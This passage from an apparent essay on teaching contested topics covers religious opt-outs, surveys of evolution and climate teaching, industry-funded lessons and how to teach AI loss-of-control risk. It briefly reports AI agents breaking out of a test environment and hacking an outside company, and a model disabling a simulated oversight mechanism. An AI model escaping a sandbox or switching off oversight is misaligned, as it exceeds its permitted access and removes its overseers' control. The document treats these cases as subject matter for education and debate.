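The first lower-court test came from Lexington, at the elementary school that one of the *Parker* families had sued. A Christian father, whom the court called Alan L., asked to withdraw his five-year-old from "ANY DEI curriculum" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The school refused because he hadn't tied the request to a religious belief or said which lessons he meant. He tried again, citing his faith and *Mahmoud*, and the school called that request too broad. In *Alan L. v. Lexington Public Schools* (2025), decided on 30 December, Judge Saylor ordered the school to let the boy skip material with LGBTQ+ characters or themes. The order didn't cover lessons on race, or on gender in general.

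The father also objected to two picture books that the school believed the order didn't cover. One was *Pink Is For Boys*, which tells children that every colour is for boys and girls. In February 2026 Saylor ruled that the school could use both, because the father's complaint described his beliefs about marriage, gender and sexuality but not about which colours or hobbies suit boys. A parent's right to withdraw a child therefore depends on the beliefs the parent has set out, and a general dislike of the school's outlook isn't enough.

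Elsewhere the decision's reach is still in dispute. American Atheists (2026), which opposes broad opt-outs, told a congressional subcommittee that two federal appeals courts had called *Mahmoud* "a narrow decision" about curricular requirements. The California Department of Education has advised schools to apply it cautiously. Katskee and Lupu (2026) expect the ruling to extend to every subject and grade. They think it may reach school management too, and cite the Supreme Court's order in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, a dispute over what California schools tell parents about a child's gender identity.

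They also think *Mahmoud* may support some claims that people once brought under the Establishment Clause. For example, if courts now tolerate more religion in the classroom, a Hindu family could presumably ask to be excused from a lesson that presents Genesis as science.

The Maryland case ended in a settlement on 19 February 2026. Montgomery County must permanently notify parents of materials on family life and sexuality and let them withdraw their children, according to Becket, the law firm that represented the parents. Moms for Liberty reported the cost in the headline *Montgomery County forced to pay religious families $1.5 million*.

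Very few families used the new right at first. The Education Law Association article reports requests from 43 families between June and September 2025, covering about 60 of the district's nearly 160,000 pupils, or one in 2,700. So few requests don't fit well with the district's earlier complaint of unmanageable absences. The count may be low partly because it covers the summer holiday and only the first weeks of term. Parents may also not have known what to object to, and a Washington Examiner opinion piece blames the district for that in its headline, *Montgomery County is still keeping parents in the dark* (2025).

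### Opt-outs and opt-ins in sex education

Most parents who withdraw a child from sex education don't need a constitutional argument, because state law lets them do it. Most states have an opt-out, and a few, including Nevada and Utah, require parents to opt in. Sotomayor notes in her dissent that most states with opt-outs limit them to a particular course or unit. These limited opt-outs are fairly easy to run, since the school knows when the unit will happen and can send the excused pupils to the library.

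States rarely publish how many parents use these rights, but the available figures are very low. School inspectors in England estimated in 2002 that parents withdrew about four pupils in every 10,000 from sex education, almost exactly the rate in Montgomery County in 2025. English parents can withdraw a child from sex education but not from science, or from lessons on friendship and family relationships. Low take-up doesn't prove that other parents approve of the lessons, because some will never have read the letter and others won't want their child to be the only one leaving the room.

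Opt-in rules reduce attendance more than opt-out rules do, because children miss the lesson if their parents forget to reply. The clearest evidence comes from surveys of pupils about drugs or sex, which commonly reach well over 80 percent of pupils when parents have to object and often only about half when parents have to consent. A state could therefore use an opt-in rule to reduce attendance at a lesson without banning anything or offending many people.

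Some AI lessons may fall under these laws by accident. A health teacher who covers companion chatbots will probably want to mention that some produce sexual conversation. In a state that requires consent for any instruction on sexuality, pupils could then need a signed form to attend the lesson. Florida's new permission rule for AI tools wouldn't apply unless the pupils used a chatbot themselves.

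### Two objections to the same AI unit

Suppose a high school makes every fifteen-year-old take a two-week civics unit on how people could lose control of AI. Two families want their children excused. The first believes that God alone will decide when human history ends, and that the unit teaches children to doubt this. The second has no religious objection but thinks the unit is propaganda for government regulation.

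The religious family could bring a claim under *Mahmoud*, though it may not win. It would have to explain exactly which belief the unit threatens, because a complaint that the lessons are frightening or un-Christian would probably fail, as the objection to *Pink Is For Boys* did. The pupils' age helps the school, since Alito thought teenagers were better able than small children to understand that a popular view may be wrong. The family has a weak case if the unit is neutral and the teacher explains why experts disagree and leaves religion alone, but a strong one if the teacher tells pupils that only engineers can save humanity and corrects a child who mentions God.

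If a judge found a burden, the school would struggle to justify refusing an opt-out. A two-week unit is easy to skip, unlike evolution, which runs through a whole biology course. Spreading the material across the year to make withdrawal impractical would be risky, because Alito wrote that schools can't escape their duty by designing lessons to make opt-outs cumbersome.

The political family can't use *Mahmoud*, because the Free Exercise Clause protects religion and their objection is to a view about regulation. The Supreme Court recognised a broader parental right in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), which lets parents direct their children's upbringing, including by choosing a private school. But in *Fields v. Palmdale School District* (2005), a case about a survey that asked young children about sex, an appeals court held that this right doesn't let parents control what a public school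 tells its pupils. That may seem unfair to the political family, whose objection could be as sincere as a religious one and perhaps better informed.

The family with the political objection may have a stronger claim under state law. Minnesota lets parents who object to a lesson's content for any reason arrange alternative instruction, although they may have to pay for it. Pennsylvania's rule covers only conflicts with religious belief, so it would not help this family.

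Either family could also object if the school made pupils declare that they hold a view. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that schools can't force children to salute the flag, and that protection doesn't depend on religion. A teacher can probably ask pupils to write an essay arguing for a slowdown in AI development, as an exercise, but probably can't make them sign a petition for one.

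In England the political family would have the stronger case. It could argue, as Dimmock did, that the school was promoting partisan views, and a judge might make the school change the unit. The religious family would have no general right to withdraw a child from civics. A successful challenge in England could change the lesson for the whole class, while an American opt-out only excuses one pupil and leaves the lesson unchanged.

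## What teachers do with a contested subject

Courts settled decades ago that American schools may teach evolution, but in 2007 only about half of high school biology teachers taught it as settled science. The others gave creationism some credence or avoided saying how certain biologists are. A teacher can do either without asking a school board, because usually no other adult is in the room.

### Biology teachers in 2007 and 2019

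We know this from two national surveys, which 926 teachers answered in 2007 and 752 in 2019. To repeat the first survey, Plutzer, Branch and Reid (2020, *Teaching evolution in U.S. public schools*) took a marketing company's list of 30,847 public high school biology teachers, divided it by state and type of area, and picked about one name in twelve at random. They sent each of these 2,503 teachers a paper questionnaire with a two-dollar bill, followed by reminders. The response rate was 40 percent, which is high for a non-government survey of teachers, and those who replied broadly resembled biology teachers as a whole.

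The researchers asked whether teachers emphasised the consensus that evolution is a fact, and whether they presented creationism or intelligent design as a valid scientific alternative. They used the answers to sort teachers into four groups:

| What the teacher emphasised | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution as settled science, with no credence to creationism | 51% | 67% |
| Both evolution and creationism (mixed messages) | 23% | 12% |
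| Neither (avoidance) | 18% | 15% |
| Creationism only | 9% | 6% |

An "avoider" in this sense may still spend weeks teaching fossils and natural selection without ever telling the class that biologists regard evolution as a fact.

The fall in mixed messages may be smaller than it looks. Plutzer and colleagues report that the share of teachers who agreed with at least one of two pro-creationist statements fell only from 21 to 18 percent, which could be due to chance. The mixed and creationist groups should consist of exactly those teachers, but in 2007 the two groups add up to nearly 32 percent, so the two sets of figures seem inconsistent. The share of teachers who strongly agreed that they emphasise the consensus on evolution rose from 30 to 47 percent. This is safer evidence that teaching improved, because it doesn't depend on the creationism questions.

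Teachers also reported spending more time on human evolution, an average of 7.7 class hours in 2019, up from 4.1. That increase is probably exaggerated too, since the paper's breakdown of the answers implies a 2019 average of about 5.5 hours.

All these figures depend on teachers describing their own lessons accurately. After the Dover ruling of 2005, a teacher who promoted creationism had a good reason not to admit it. In 2007, 53 percent of teachers either skipped the question about intelligent design as a valid alternative or marked it "not applicable", compared with 29 percent in 2019. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from teachers becoming more willing to answer. (Two of the three authors work for the National Center for Science Education, so they have a stake in the subject. The third, the political scientist Eric Plutzer, ran the fieldwork and the analysis.)

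### Why evolution teaching improved

The change probably didn't come only from new teachers, though nearly everyone who started after 2007 trained after the Dover ruling. In 2019, 67 percent of those who had already been teaching in 2007 taught evolution as settled science, almost the same as the 68 percent of newer teachers. Many experienced teachers must have changed their lessons, unless those who resisted evolution were also much more likely to leave the profession.

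New standards may have helped a little. The share of teachers sending mixed messages about evolution fell from 27 to 12 percent in states that adopted the Next Generation Science Standards, and from 20 to 13 percent in states whose standards had a different basis. However, the adopting states started with more mixed messages, so they had more room to improve. By 2019, 69 percent of their teachers taught evolution as settled science, against 66 percent in the other states, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

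Plutzer and colleagues offer training as a third explanation. Among teachers who had taken one continuing-education course on evolution, 78 percent taught it as settled science, compared with 65 percent of those who had taken none. Part of this gap would probably exist without the courses, since teachers who like evolution are more likely to take one.

Training has the best chance with the many teachers who are unsure how to handle the subject. Sixty percent of the teachers who endorsed only creationism personally believed that humans did not evolve, even with God's guidance, compared with 25 percent of avoiders and 12 percent of teachers who sent mixed messages.

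Teachers who accept evolution can still have reasons to hold back when teaching it. *An Evolving Controversy* (Berkman and Plutzer, 2012) reports that some said it seemed immodest or arrogant to deny that there are two sides. They also teach the children of people who disagree with them. Berkman and Plutzer interpret a 2005 poll as showing that only 22 percent of the public wanted schools to teach evolution alone.

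The 2019 survey also included 678 middle school science teachers, who teach everything from geology to cell biology. Forty-two percent had never taken a college course that covered any evolution, and about one in five gave students mixed messages about it. Most teachers who teach a unit on AI will be in a similar position, with even less relevant training.

### Climate lessons and the teacher's politics

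Climate change is a newer classroom subject, and researchers first surveyed a national sample of science teachers about it in the 2014–15 school year. In *Climate confusion among U.S. teachers*, Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues analysed answers from 1,500 middle and high school teachers. The fuller report, *Mixed Messages* (Plutzer, Hannah and colleagues, 2016), gives a response rate of 37 percent.

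Roughly three in four teachers spent at least one class hour on recent global warming, but the typical teacher spent only one or two. Almost all earth science teachers covered it, for an average of six hours, while only about half of physics teachers did.

Of the teachers who covered global warming, 54 percent emphasised the scientific consensus that people are causing it. Another 31 percent emphasised both that consensus and the claim that "many scientists" blame natural causes. Ten percent emphasised only natural causes, and 5 percent emphasised neither explanation.

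Angry parents don't seem to be the main reason. Only 4.4 percent of teachers reported pressure not to teach climate change, and slightly more, 6.1 percent, reported pressure to teach it, mostly from other teachers. (Teachers may censor themselves before anyone complains, which this question wouldn't detect.)

Many of the teachers didn't know the subject well. Plutzer and colleagues found that 57 percent had not had even one class session on climate change in college. When asked to plan a short unit on greenhouse gases and global warming, 42 percent gave high priority to ozone depletion, which is largely a separate problem. Most also didn't know how widely scientists agree, and a teacher who thinks scientists are divided will naturally tell the class so. Only 30 percent of middle school teachers and 45 percent of high school teachers knew that more than four in five climate scientists hold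 people mainly responsible for the warming.

But teachers' politics predicted what they taught better than any measure of their education or knowledge. Plutzer and colleagues asked how far teachers agreed that it isn't the government's business to protect people from themselves. Those who leaned towards that view were the most willing to teach both sides. More science courses might do little for some teachers, since their doubts are partly about what governments would do with the science.

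Teachers were also much more likely to discuss personal habits than public policy. Of those who covered global warming, 88 percent discussed things pupils could do themselves, such as walking to school or turning off lights, but only 29 percent discussed policies such as carbon taxes.

The National Center for Science Education's *Climate change education in U.S. middle schools* reports that middle school teachers had improved in most respects by 2019. Those who taught climate change spent 6.5 hours on it, up from 4.4, and more of them emphasised the consensus. But as the hours increased, the share of teachers who gave time to doubts about human causes also rose, from 35 to 43 percent.

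### When teachers think the state wants both sides

Some state officials have asked teachers to present both sides of climate change. *Teacher perceptions of state standards and climate change pedagogy* (2020) compares three groups from the same survey of 1,500 teachers: those who thought their state's standards emphasised human causes, those who thought the standards emphasised natural causes or both sides, and those who knew of no climate standards.

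Teachers who believed their state had climate standards spent about two hours more on the topic than those who didn't, whether they thought the standards called for both sides or emphasised human causes. That is a large difference, since the average was 3.4 hours. Compared with teachers who knew of no standards, those who thought the standards called for both sides were less likely to teach the scientific consensus, and those who thought the standards emphasised human causes were no more likely to teach it.

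This result is based on an index of five classroom practices, such as giving equal time to doubts about human causes. A teacher also loses a point for letting pupils discuss the controversy without taking a position herself, which seems a bit harsh.

More seriously, the study relies on what teachers believed about their standards. About 47 percent of teachers in states that had adopted the Next Generation Science Standards thought their state had climate standards, compared with 45 percent elsewhere. Many teachers evidently hadn't read the new standards, or their schools hadn't started using them. Teachers who like presenting both sides may also assume that the state's standards support this. The result is therefore weak evidence that changing the standards would change the lessons.

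Teachers' own knowledge and ideology mattered more than their views about the standards. Those views explained 3 percent of the variation in how they taught the consensus, and adding knowledge and ideology raised this to 19 percent.

SERC's *Climate Change in State Science Standards* points out that standards make complaints easier to answer, because a teacher can explain that the state expects the lesson. Few teachers could say this about a lesson on loss of control over AI.

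### Why teachers take free lessons, and who supplies them

Standards list what pupils should learn but don't include lessons. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Oil's pipeline to America's schools* (2017), David Evans, who then ran the National Science Teachers Association, said this left an opening for anyone with a point of view, "whether it's an oil company or an environmental concern." Teachers who don't know the subject are more likely to take whatever is free, attractive and ready to use, because they are less able to write their own lessons or spot what is missing from someone else's.

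Oil and gas producers in Oklahoma fund a state agency, the Oklahoma Energy Resources Board, which spent about $40 million on school programmes over two decades. About 14,000 teachers attended its workshops, and at one of them teachers took away tubs with up to $1,200 worth of calculators, lab equipment and other supplies. An estimated 98 percent of the state's school districts used the board's lessons. In one storybook, a boy called Petro Pete wakes to find that everything made from petroleum has vanished.

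OERB's lessons had almost nothing on climate change. The state education department promoted them but had not reviewed them. Jennifer Merritt, who taught six-year-olds, said that without the materials "I probably wouldn't have taught first graders about energy." Her pupils learned something about energy, so the lessons had some value. The programme is still running, and OERB's *Free Resources* advertises nine free curricula to teachers who attend a workshop.

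In 2017 the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change, mailed a book called *Why Scientists Disagree About Global Warming*, with a DVD, to 25,000 science teachers and planned to reach more than 200,000. In the covering letter, it asked them to "consider the possibility" that the science was unsettled, according to Worth (2017) in *Climate Change Skeptic Group Seeks to Influence 200,000 Teachers*. Heartland later sent two more batches, according to PBS's *Democrats condemn climate change skeptics for targeting teachers*. Scientists who reviewed the book for Climate Feedback's *Report Heartland Institute sent to influence US teachers on climate change* gave it an F.

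The mailing probably changed few lessons. Plutzer told Worth that teachers who accepted the climate consensus would dismiss the book, while doubters might welcome it. One teacher kept his copy away from a sceptical colleague for that reason. Another used hers to show pupils its errors, according to Inside Climate News' *Educators Decry Conservative Group’s Climate ‘Propaganda’ Sent to Schoolteachers*.

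Oklahoma's approach seems far more likely to work. A teacher can notice a false claim about temperatures and look it up, but she has little reason to wonder what a cheerful lesson on oil drilling leaves out.

### Who trains teachers in AI

Many teachers are now in the same position with AI. *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) reports that 42 percent of teachers said in early 2026 that they had received no training on using generative AI in the classroom, down from almost 60 percent in October 2024. The figure has probably fallen further. *Teachers Pinpoint What’s Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that most educators had now had some training. *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) found that most teacher education programmes also offer at least some instruction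 on AI.

Much of the training is about saving time. A Connecticut principal told Heubeck that his school began with lesson planning, scheduling and emails to parents, and that moving beyond this had been harder. A teacher could complete such a course without learning why a chatbot invents sources, let alone why an AI system might resist being switched off. Official guidance rarely fills the gap. The Gallup survey found that most teachers had no formal guidance on AI, and Education Week (2026) reported that 34 percent had not received even informal advice.

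In autumn 2024, 39 percent of high-poverty districts trained teachers on AI, compared with 67 percent of low-poverty districts, according to K-12 Dive. If untrained teachers rely most on free materials, the suppliers of those materials will influence the poorest pupils most.

AI companies are among the main suppliers of teacher training on AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million in 2025 to the American Federation of Teachers' training academy, which held its first session in New York on 18 March 2026, as Vilcarino noted. The money comes to about $58 for each of the 400,000 teachers the academy hopes to train. The Oklahoma board spent roughly $2,900 for each teacher who attended a workshop, although that also paid for classroom supplies and pupils' trips. The academy can probably afford to give most teachers only a short course.

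The companies also offer courses directly. Google has a free two-hour course on generative AI for teachers, and OpenAI released a one-hour course on ChatGPT with Common Sense Media in 2024. Introductory courses like these mainly teach how to use the tools well. Their warnings tend to be about false answers, bias and privacy, which are sensible concerns for someone about to use a chatbot with children.

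Safety campaigners emphasize catastrophe much more. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offers a free textbook that covers weapons, races between AI developers and systems that escape human control. But it is a university-level book, and a ninth-grade teacher would have to do a lot of work to turn it into a 45-minute lesson.

A busy teacher can easily find free help with chatbot errors but will struggle to find a short, balanced lesson on losing control of AI. An AI company doesn't need to deny the gravest risks to keep them out of class, just as the Oklahoma board didn't need to deny climate change. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because some of their leaders warn about those risks in public. Campaigners could also mislead pupils by omission, for example by describing how AI might cause human extinction without mentioning the experts who find this far-fetched.

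### What teachers will probably do with AI risk

Teachers who avoid AI risk will probably do so mostly by choosing the safer parts of the subject. Climate teachers preferred to discuss turning off lights rather than carbon taxes, and AI teachers can make a similar choice by covering false answers and deepfakes and leaving no time for the rest. If a national survey asked teachers who cover AI which risks they discuss, a reasonable guess is that a large majority would mention false answers and fewer than a third would mention loss of control. Many other teachers won't cover AI at all, because few states have decided which course it belongs in.

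The term "mixed messages" needs a narrower definition for AI than for evolution. A teacher who says that experts disagree about the chance of losing control of AI is describing the field correctly. She sends a mixed message if she contradicts herself on a point that researchers have settled. For example, she might warn pupils that chatbots invent sources and then hand out a chatbot's reading list without checking it. Or she might describe the experiment in which a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then tell the class that such things only happen in films. Teachers who don't know the subject will make these mistakes unintentionally, much as teachers covering climate change mistakenly brought in the ozone layer.

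Teachers' politics may also affect how they teach AI risk. Many proposals for preventing people from losing control of AI involve regulating companies, so teachers who distrust government may play down the danger and those who favour regulation may exaggerate it. Lessons on chatbot errors will probably vary less, because a teacher can recommend checking an answer without supporting any law.

The evolution surveys suggest that subject training and clear standards would help, though neither has strong evidence behind it. For AI, subject training would cover how models learn, why they fail and what safety experiments have found. A course on writing prompts would not replace this training. The standards should name the risks pupils need to understand. They should not include a general requirement to teach both sides, because teachers could take it as permission to treat every claim about AI as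 equally doubtful.

Persuading teachers to attend a course on AI risk may be difficult. Two-thirds of science teachers wanted a course on climate change, but 37 percent of teachers in Heubeck's article were only slightly eager, or not at all eager, to learn about integrating AI into their teaching. That question was about using AI, however. Some of the reluctant teachers dislike the technology and might gladly attend a course on its risks.

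The improvement in evolution teaching took up to twelve years, even though the subject's basic facts hardly changed. Teachers who cover AI will need to update their lessons far more often, but in early 2026 only 9 percent of teachers had ongoing training.

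## When a lesson should present more than one side

For decades, scientists have advised schools to teach the consensus and ignore demands for balance, but that advice only works where there is a consensus. Biologists agree on evolution, so a teacher who presents creationism as a scientific alternative misinforms her pupils about what biologists think. Many AI researchers are sceptical about loss of control over AI, and a teacher who covers that risk without mentioning the sceptics also misinforms her pupils.

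### How far experts agree on evolution and warming

In the survey that Arold cites, 98 percent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted human evolution. For climate change, researchers have measured agreement mainly by reading papers. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate the summaries of 11,944 papers. About two-thirds of the summaries didn't address what causes warming. Of those that did, 97 percent endorsed a human cause. A paper on measuring glaciers has little reason to restate the cause of warming, though critics have emphasized the two-thirds that didn't address it. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) repeated the exercise with newer papers and estimated agreement at above 99 percent.

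This consensus is about what causes climate change. Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring, and atmospheric research can't determine how much voters should spend on preventing it. A good climate lesson therefore already includes both settled and open questions.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known evidence on AI comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run four times. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. It paid people to take part, and 2,778 did, a response rate of 15 percent.

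The team asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

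The numbers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Two had a median of 5 percent, but the version about people being unable to control advanced AI had a median of 10 percent. These answers are inconsistent if taken literally, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Most researchers probably don't have a precise figure in mind, so a teacher shouldn't present 5 percent as a measurement.

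The 85 percent who didn't reply might be less worried than those who did. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer, which is that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5 percent. But some sceptics do stay away on purpose. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "existential-risk perspective".

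A team at University College London (UCL) avoided that problem by asking researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In the summer of 2024, 4,260 researchers responded, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts objects that only 4 percent of the people UCL contacted replied, though it has an interest in defending its own survey.

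The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' survey is better evidence of whether researchers dismiss the danger, and UCL's of how much attention they give it.

Both surveys are also getting old. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In November, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing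 or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Worry seems to be growing, although 25 interviews can't give a percentage for the whole field, and researchers can favour a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

The answer depends heavily on whom a school asks. At a public Harvard event on the subject, the median answer before the talks was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and found a median of 10 percent, with nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. A pupil who asks a chatbot will therefore probably get a reasonable-looking number but no idea how widely human experts disagree.

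### The worried case and the sceptical case

The case for concern starts with AI systems that do AI research. If they can build better systems, which then build better ones still, their abilities may grow faster than people can learn to check them. Each AI company also fears that its rivals will overtake it if it slows down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

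These employees can point to events as well as forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the same article, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

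Some critics think such warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Nanda and others recorded their views for a safety nonprofit, Palisade Research, and participants insisted they were sincere. Telling customers that a product may kill them seems an unlikely way to sell it, but people who volunteer for a safety group's videos are not a fair sample of company staff.

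Many sceptics no longer claim that AI is overrated. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it has effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They also want many kinds of protection against AI's dangers, because they don't think society should rely on giving every model the right goals.

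They also reply more directly to the worry about self-improvement. AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, the self-improvement that the worried researchers fear may stall.

The argument about human bottlenecks seems strongest where an AI system needs somebody's permission, as when a drug company has to wait for a regulator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without waiting for anyone. The argument about research is easier to test, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials with newer models. If agents begin to produce original AI research that experts accept, the sceptical case will be much weaker. A class could discuss this result now and look up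 the next one a year later.

Part of the disagreement is about how much to speculate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", when earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. Its author, an academic, adds that it is now very hard to find a task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

A teacher can't resolve experts' disagreements about AI risk by averaging their views, because a figure halfway between two experts' estimates may seem implausible to both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own research.

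### Three tests for an open question

A teacher can treat a question as open, presenting the competing answers fairly without steering pupils towards one, or as settled, explaining the answer and the reasons for it in the hope that pupils will accept it. Philosophers of education have proposed three main tests for choosing between these approaches.

Under the behavioural test, a question is open if people disagree about it. The test is easy to apply, but a minority could make any question count as open by disagreeing loudly enough. Supporters can limit the test to reasonable people, but then someone has to judge who is being reasonable, usually by looking at their evidence.

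In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Hand defends the epistemic test, under which a question is open only if more than one answer is consistent with reason. He thinks schools should help pupils think rationally, and that they fail to do so when they present a well-supported answer as one opinion among several. The main difficulty is that teachers and officials have to judge the evidence and can get it wrong.

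The education scholar Diana Hess developed a political test with Paula McAvoy in *The Political Classroom* (2015). Under this test, a question is live if it appears in elections, legislatures, courts or political movements. Pupils will soon vote on such questions, so they need practice in discussing them with people who disagree. Hess and McAvoy use the test mainly for policy questions, and they don't want teachers to reopen factual questions that the evidence has answered.

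The choice of test matters for evolution, which still divides the public, as the school board elections in Kansas showed. Under the behavioural and political tests alone, schools might have to present creationism as a serious rival to evolution in biology. Under the epistemic test they shouldn't, regardless of election results. A climate teacher can treat the cause of warming as settled but present a carbon tax as an open question, because the tax counts as controversial under all three tests.

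### Four claims about AI

The three tests give different results for different claims about AI:

| Claim | Do reasonable people disagree? | Does the evidence leave it open? | Is it politically live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make errors | No | No | No |
| Models have broken into outside systems during tests | Not about whether it happened | Only what it means | Yes, over how to respond |
| AI will cut entry-level jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
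| AI may escape human control | Yes, mainly over how likely it is | Yes | Yes, mainly over whether to slow down |

Teachers can teach as fact that chatbots sometimes invent sources. Debating this would waste a lesson, but pupils could usefully argue about how often a chatbot must be right before they rely on it.

When a lesson covers the claim about break-ins, the teacher should present the July incident as a fact and leave its meaning open. OpenAI paused some of its development work after the incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Describing the incident as something "some people believe" would confuse students about whether it happened. But people can accept that it happened and still disagree about what it means. One researcher may see an early form of losing control, while another sees a badly secured test that engineers can fix.

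The claim about jobs is too vague to test until pupils decide which jobs it covers, in which country and by what year. Even a clear fall in hiring wouldn't be conclusive, since employers also hire fewer young people when the economy is weak. Workers' fears still matter politically. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is losing his job, and about eight in ten adults want the government to treat protecting workers as a high priority.

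The claim that AI may escape human control is much less controversial than the claim that it probably will. A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the researchers who answered gave the worst outcome a 5 percent chance or higher. Pupils should learn that many experts take the possibility seriously and that its likelihood is an open question.

The politics are similar. Almost everyone wants people to stay in control of AI, but whether to slow its development is in real dispute. Axios quotes the US Treasury Secretary as ruling out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Even teachers with strong views on a slowdown should therefore let pupils make up their own minds about it.

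### What the academic freedom laws got wrong

Opponents of evolution have long known that people find it appealing to treat a question as open. *Evolution in the Science Curriculum* (Diamond, 2014) notes that advocates of intelligent design borrowed liberal-sounding language such as "balance" and "teach all sides". The Discovery Institute would rather have schools teach the strengths and weaknesses of evolution than force them to teach intelligent design.

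Louisiana wrote similar language into law in June 2008, a few months after a proposed "academic freedom" clause failed in Florida. Under the Louisiana Science Education Act, the state board must help schools promote "critical thinking skills, logical analysis, and open and objective discussion" of scientific theories. Its examples are evolution, the origins of life, global warming and human cloning. Teachers must cover the standard textbook but can then add materials that critique the theories.

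Tennessee's version became law in 2012 without the governor's signature. It bars officials from stopping teachers who help pupils review the "scientific strengths and scientific weaknesses" of theories in their course. West Virginia's shorter 2024 law protects teachers who answer pupils' questions about scientific theories of how the universe or life began. The original bill would have let them teach intelligent design by name, but senators removed the phrase.

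Nearly every word of the Louisiana and Tennessee laws is harmless on its own, and few teachers oppose critical thinking, but the list of subjects encourages pupils to infer that scientists doubt the theories on it. Biologists have no more doubt about evolution than chemists have about atoms, yet no legislator thought teachers needed special protection to discuss the weaknesses of atomic theory.

The same language works much better for loss of control. "Review the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments that people could lose control of AI" is a good instruction because both sides have serious arguments, and pupils would correctly learn that experts disagree. The wording would be misleading again if a state applied it to the claim that chatbots make errors.

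Even for an open question, though, copying these laws would be a mistake. They protect the teacher's freedom to add material, but they don't require that material to be accurate or to represent the experts fairly. A teacher could supplement the lesson with one company's free lesson or one campaign group's film. A state could also list AI's dangers as a topic for criticism and leave out companies' claims about its benefits, which would teach pupils to doubt only the warnings. The Tennessee law might not cover the lesson anyway, since it deals with scientific theories and a civics teacher would be discussing a forecast.

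A better rule would identify which question is open. It could ask teachers to present the best arguments on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and to treat documented incidents as facts. That would make it less likely to repeat the problem in climate teaching, where teachers who thought their state wanted both sides were less likely to teach the consensus.

### Whether balance makes pupils complacent

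Some people who fear AI catastrophe would rather not have balanced lessons, because they worry that a fifteen-year-old who hears that experts disagree will conclude there is nothing to worry about. Industries have exploited this reaction before. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "Doubt is our product", and in 1998 the oil industry planned to promote uncertainty about climate science in schools.

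Experimental evidence also suggests that balance can mislead. In *Can Journalistic False Balance Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts than other participants did, even though they had the full count. Hearing one worried and one sceptical guest speaker might similarly leave pupils thinking that AI researchers are evenly divided.

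But the objection is mostly a reason to teach disagreement well. Suppose engineers disagreed about whether a school hall had a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of collapsing this year. No sensible head teacher would hold assembly there until the engineers had settled it. Pupils who understand this example will see that uncertainty about AI is not reassuring. Before introducing any individual expert, a teacher can also show the class the full range of researchers' views and how common each one is.

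If a teacher leaves out the sceptics, pupils can still find Kapoor and colleagues' arguments in a few minutes. Those who discover that she hid them may stop trusting her about the dangers as well.

### Whether teaching the subject is advocacy

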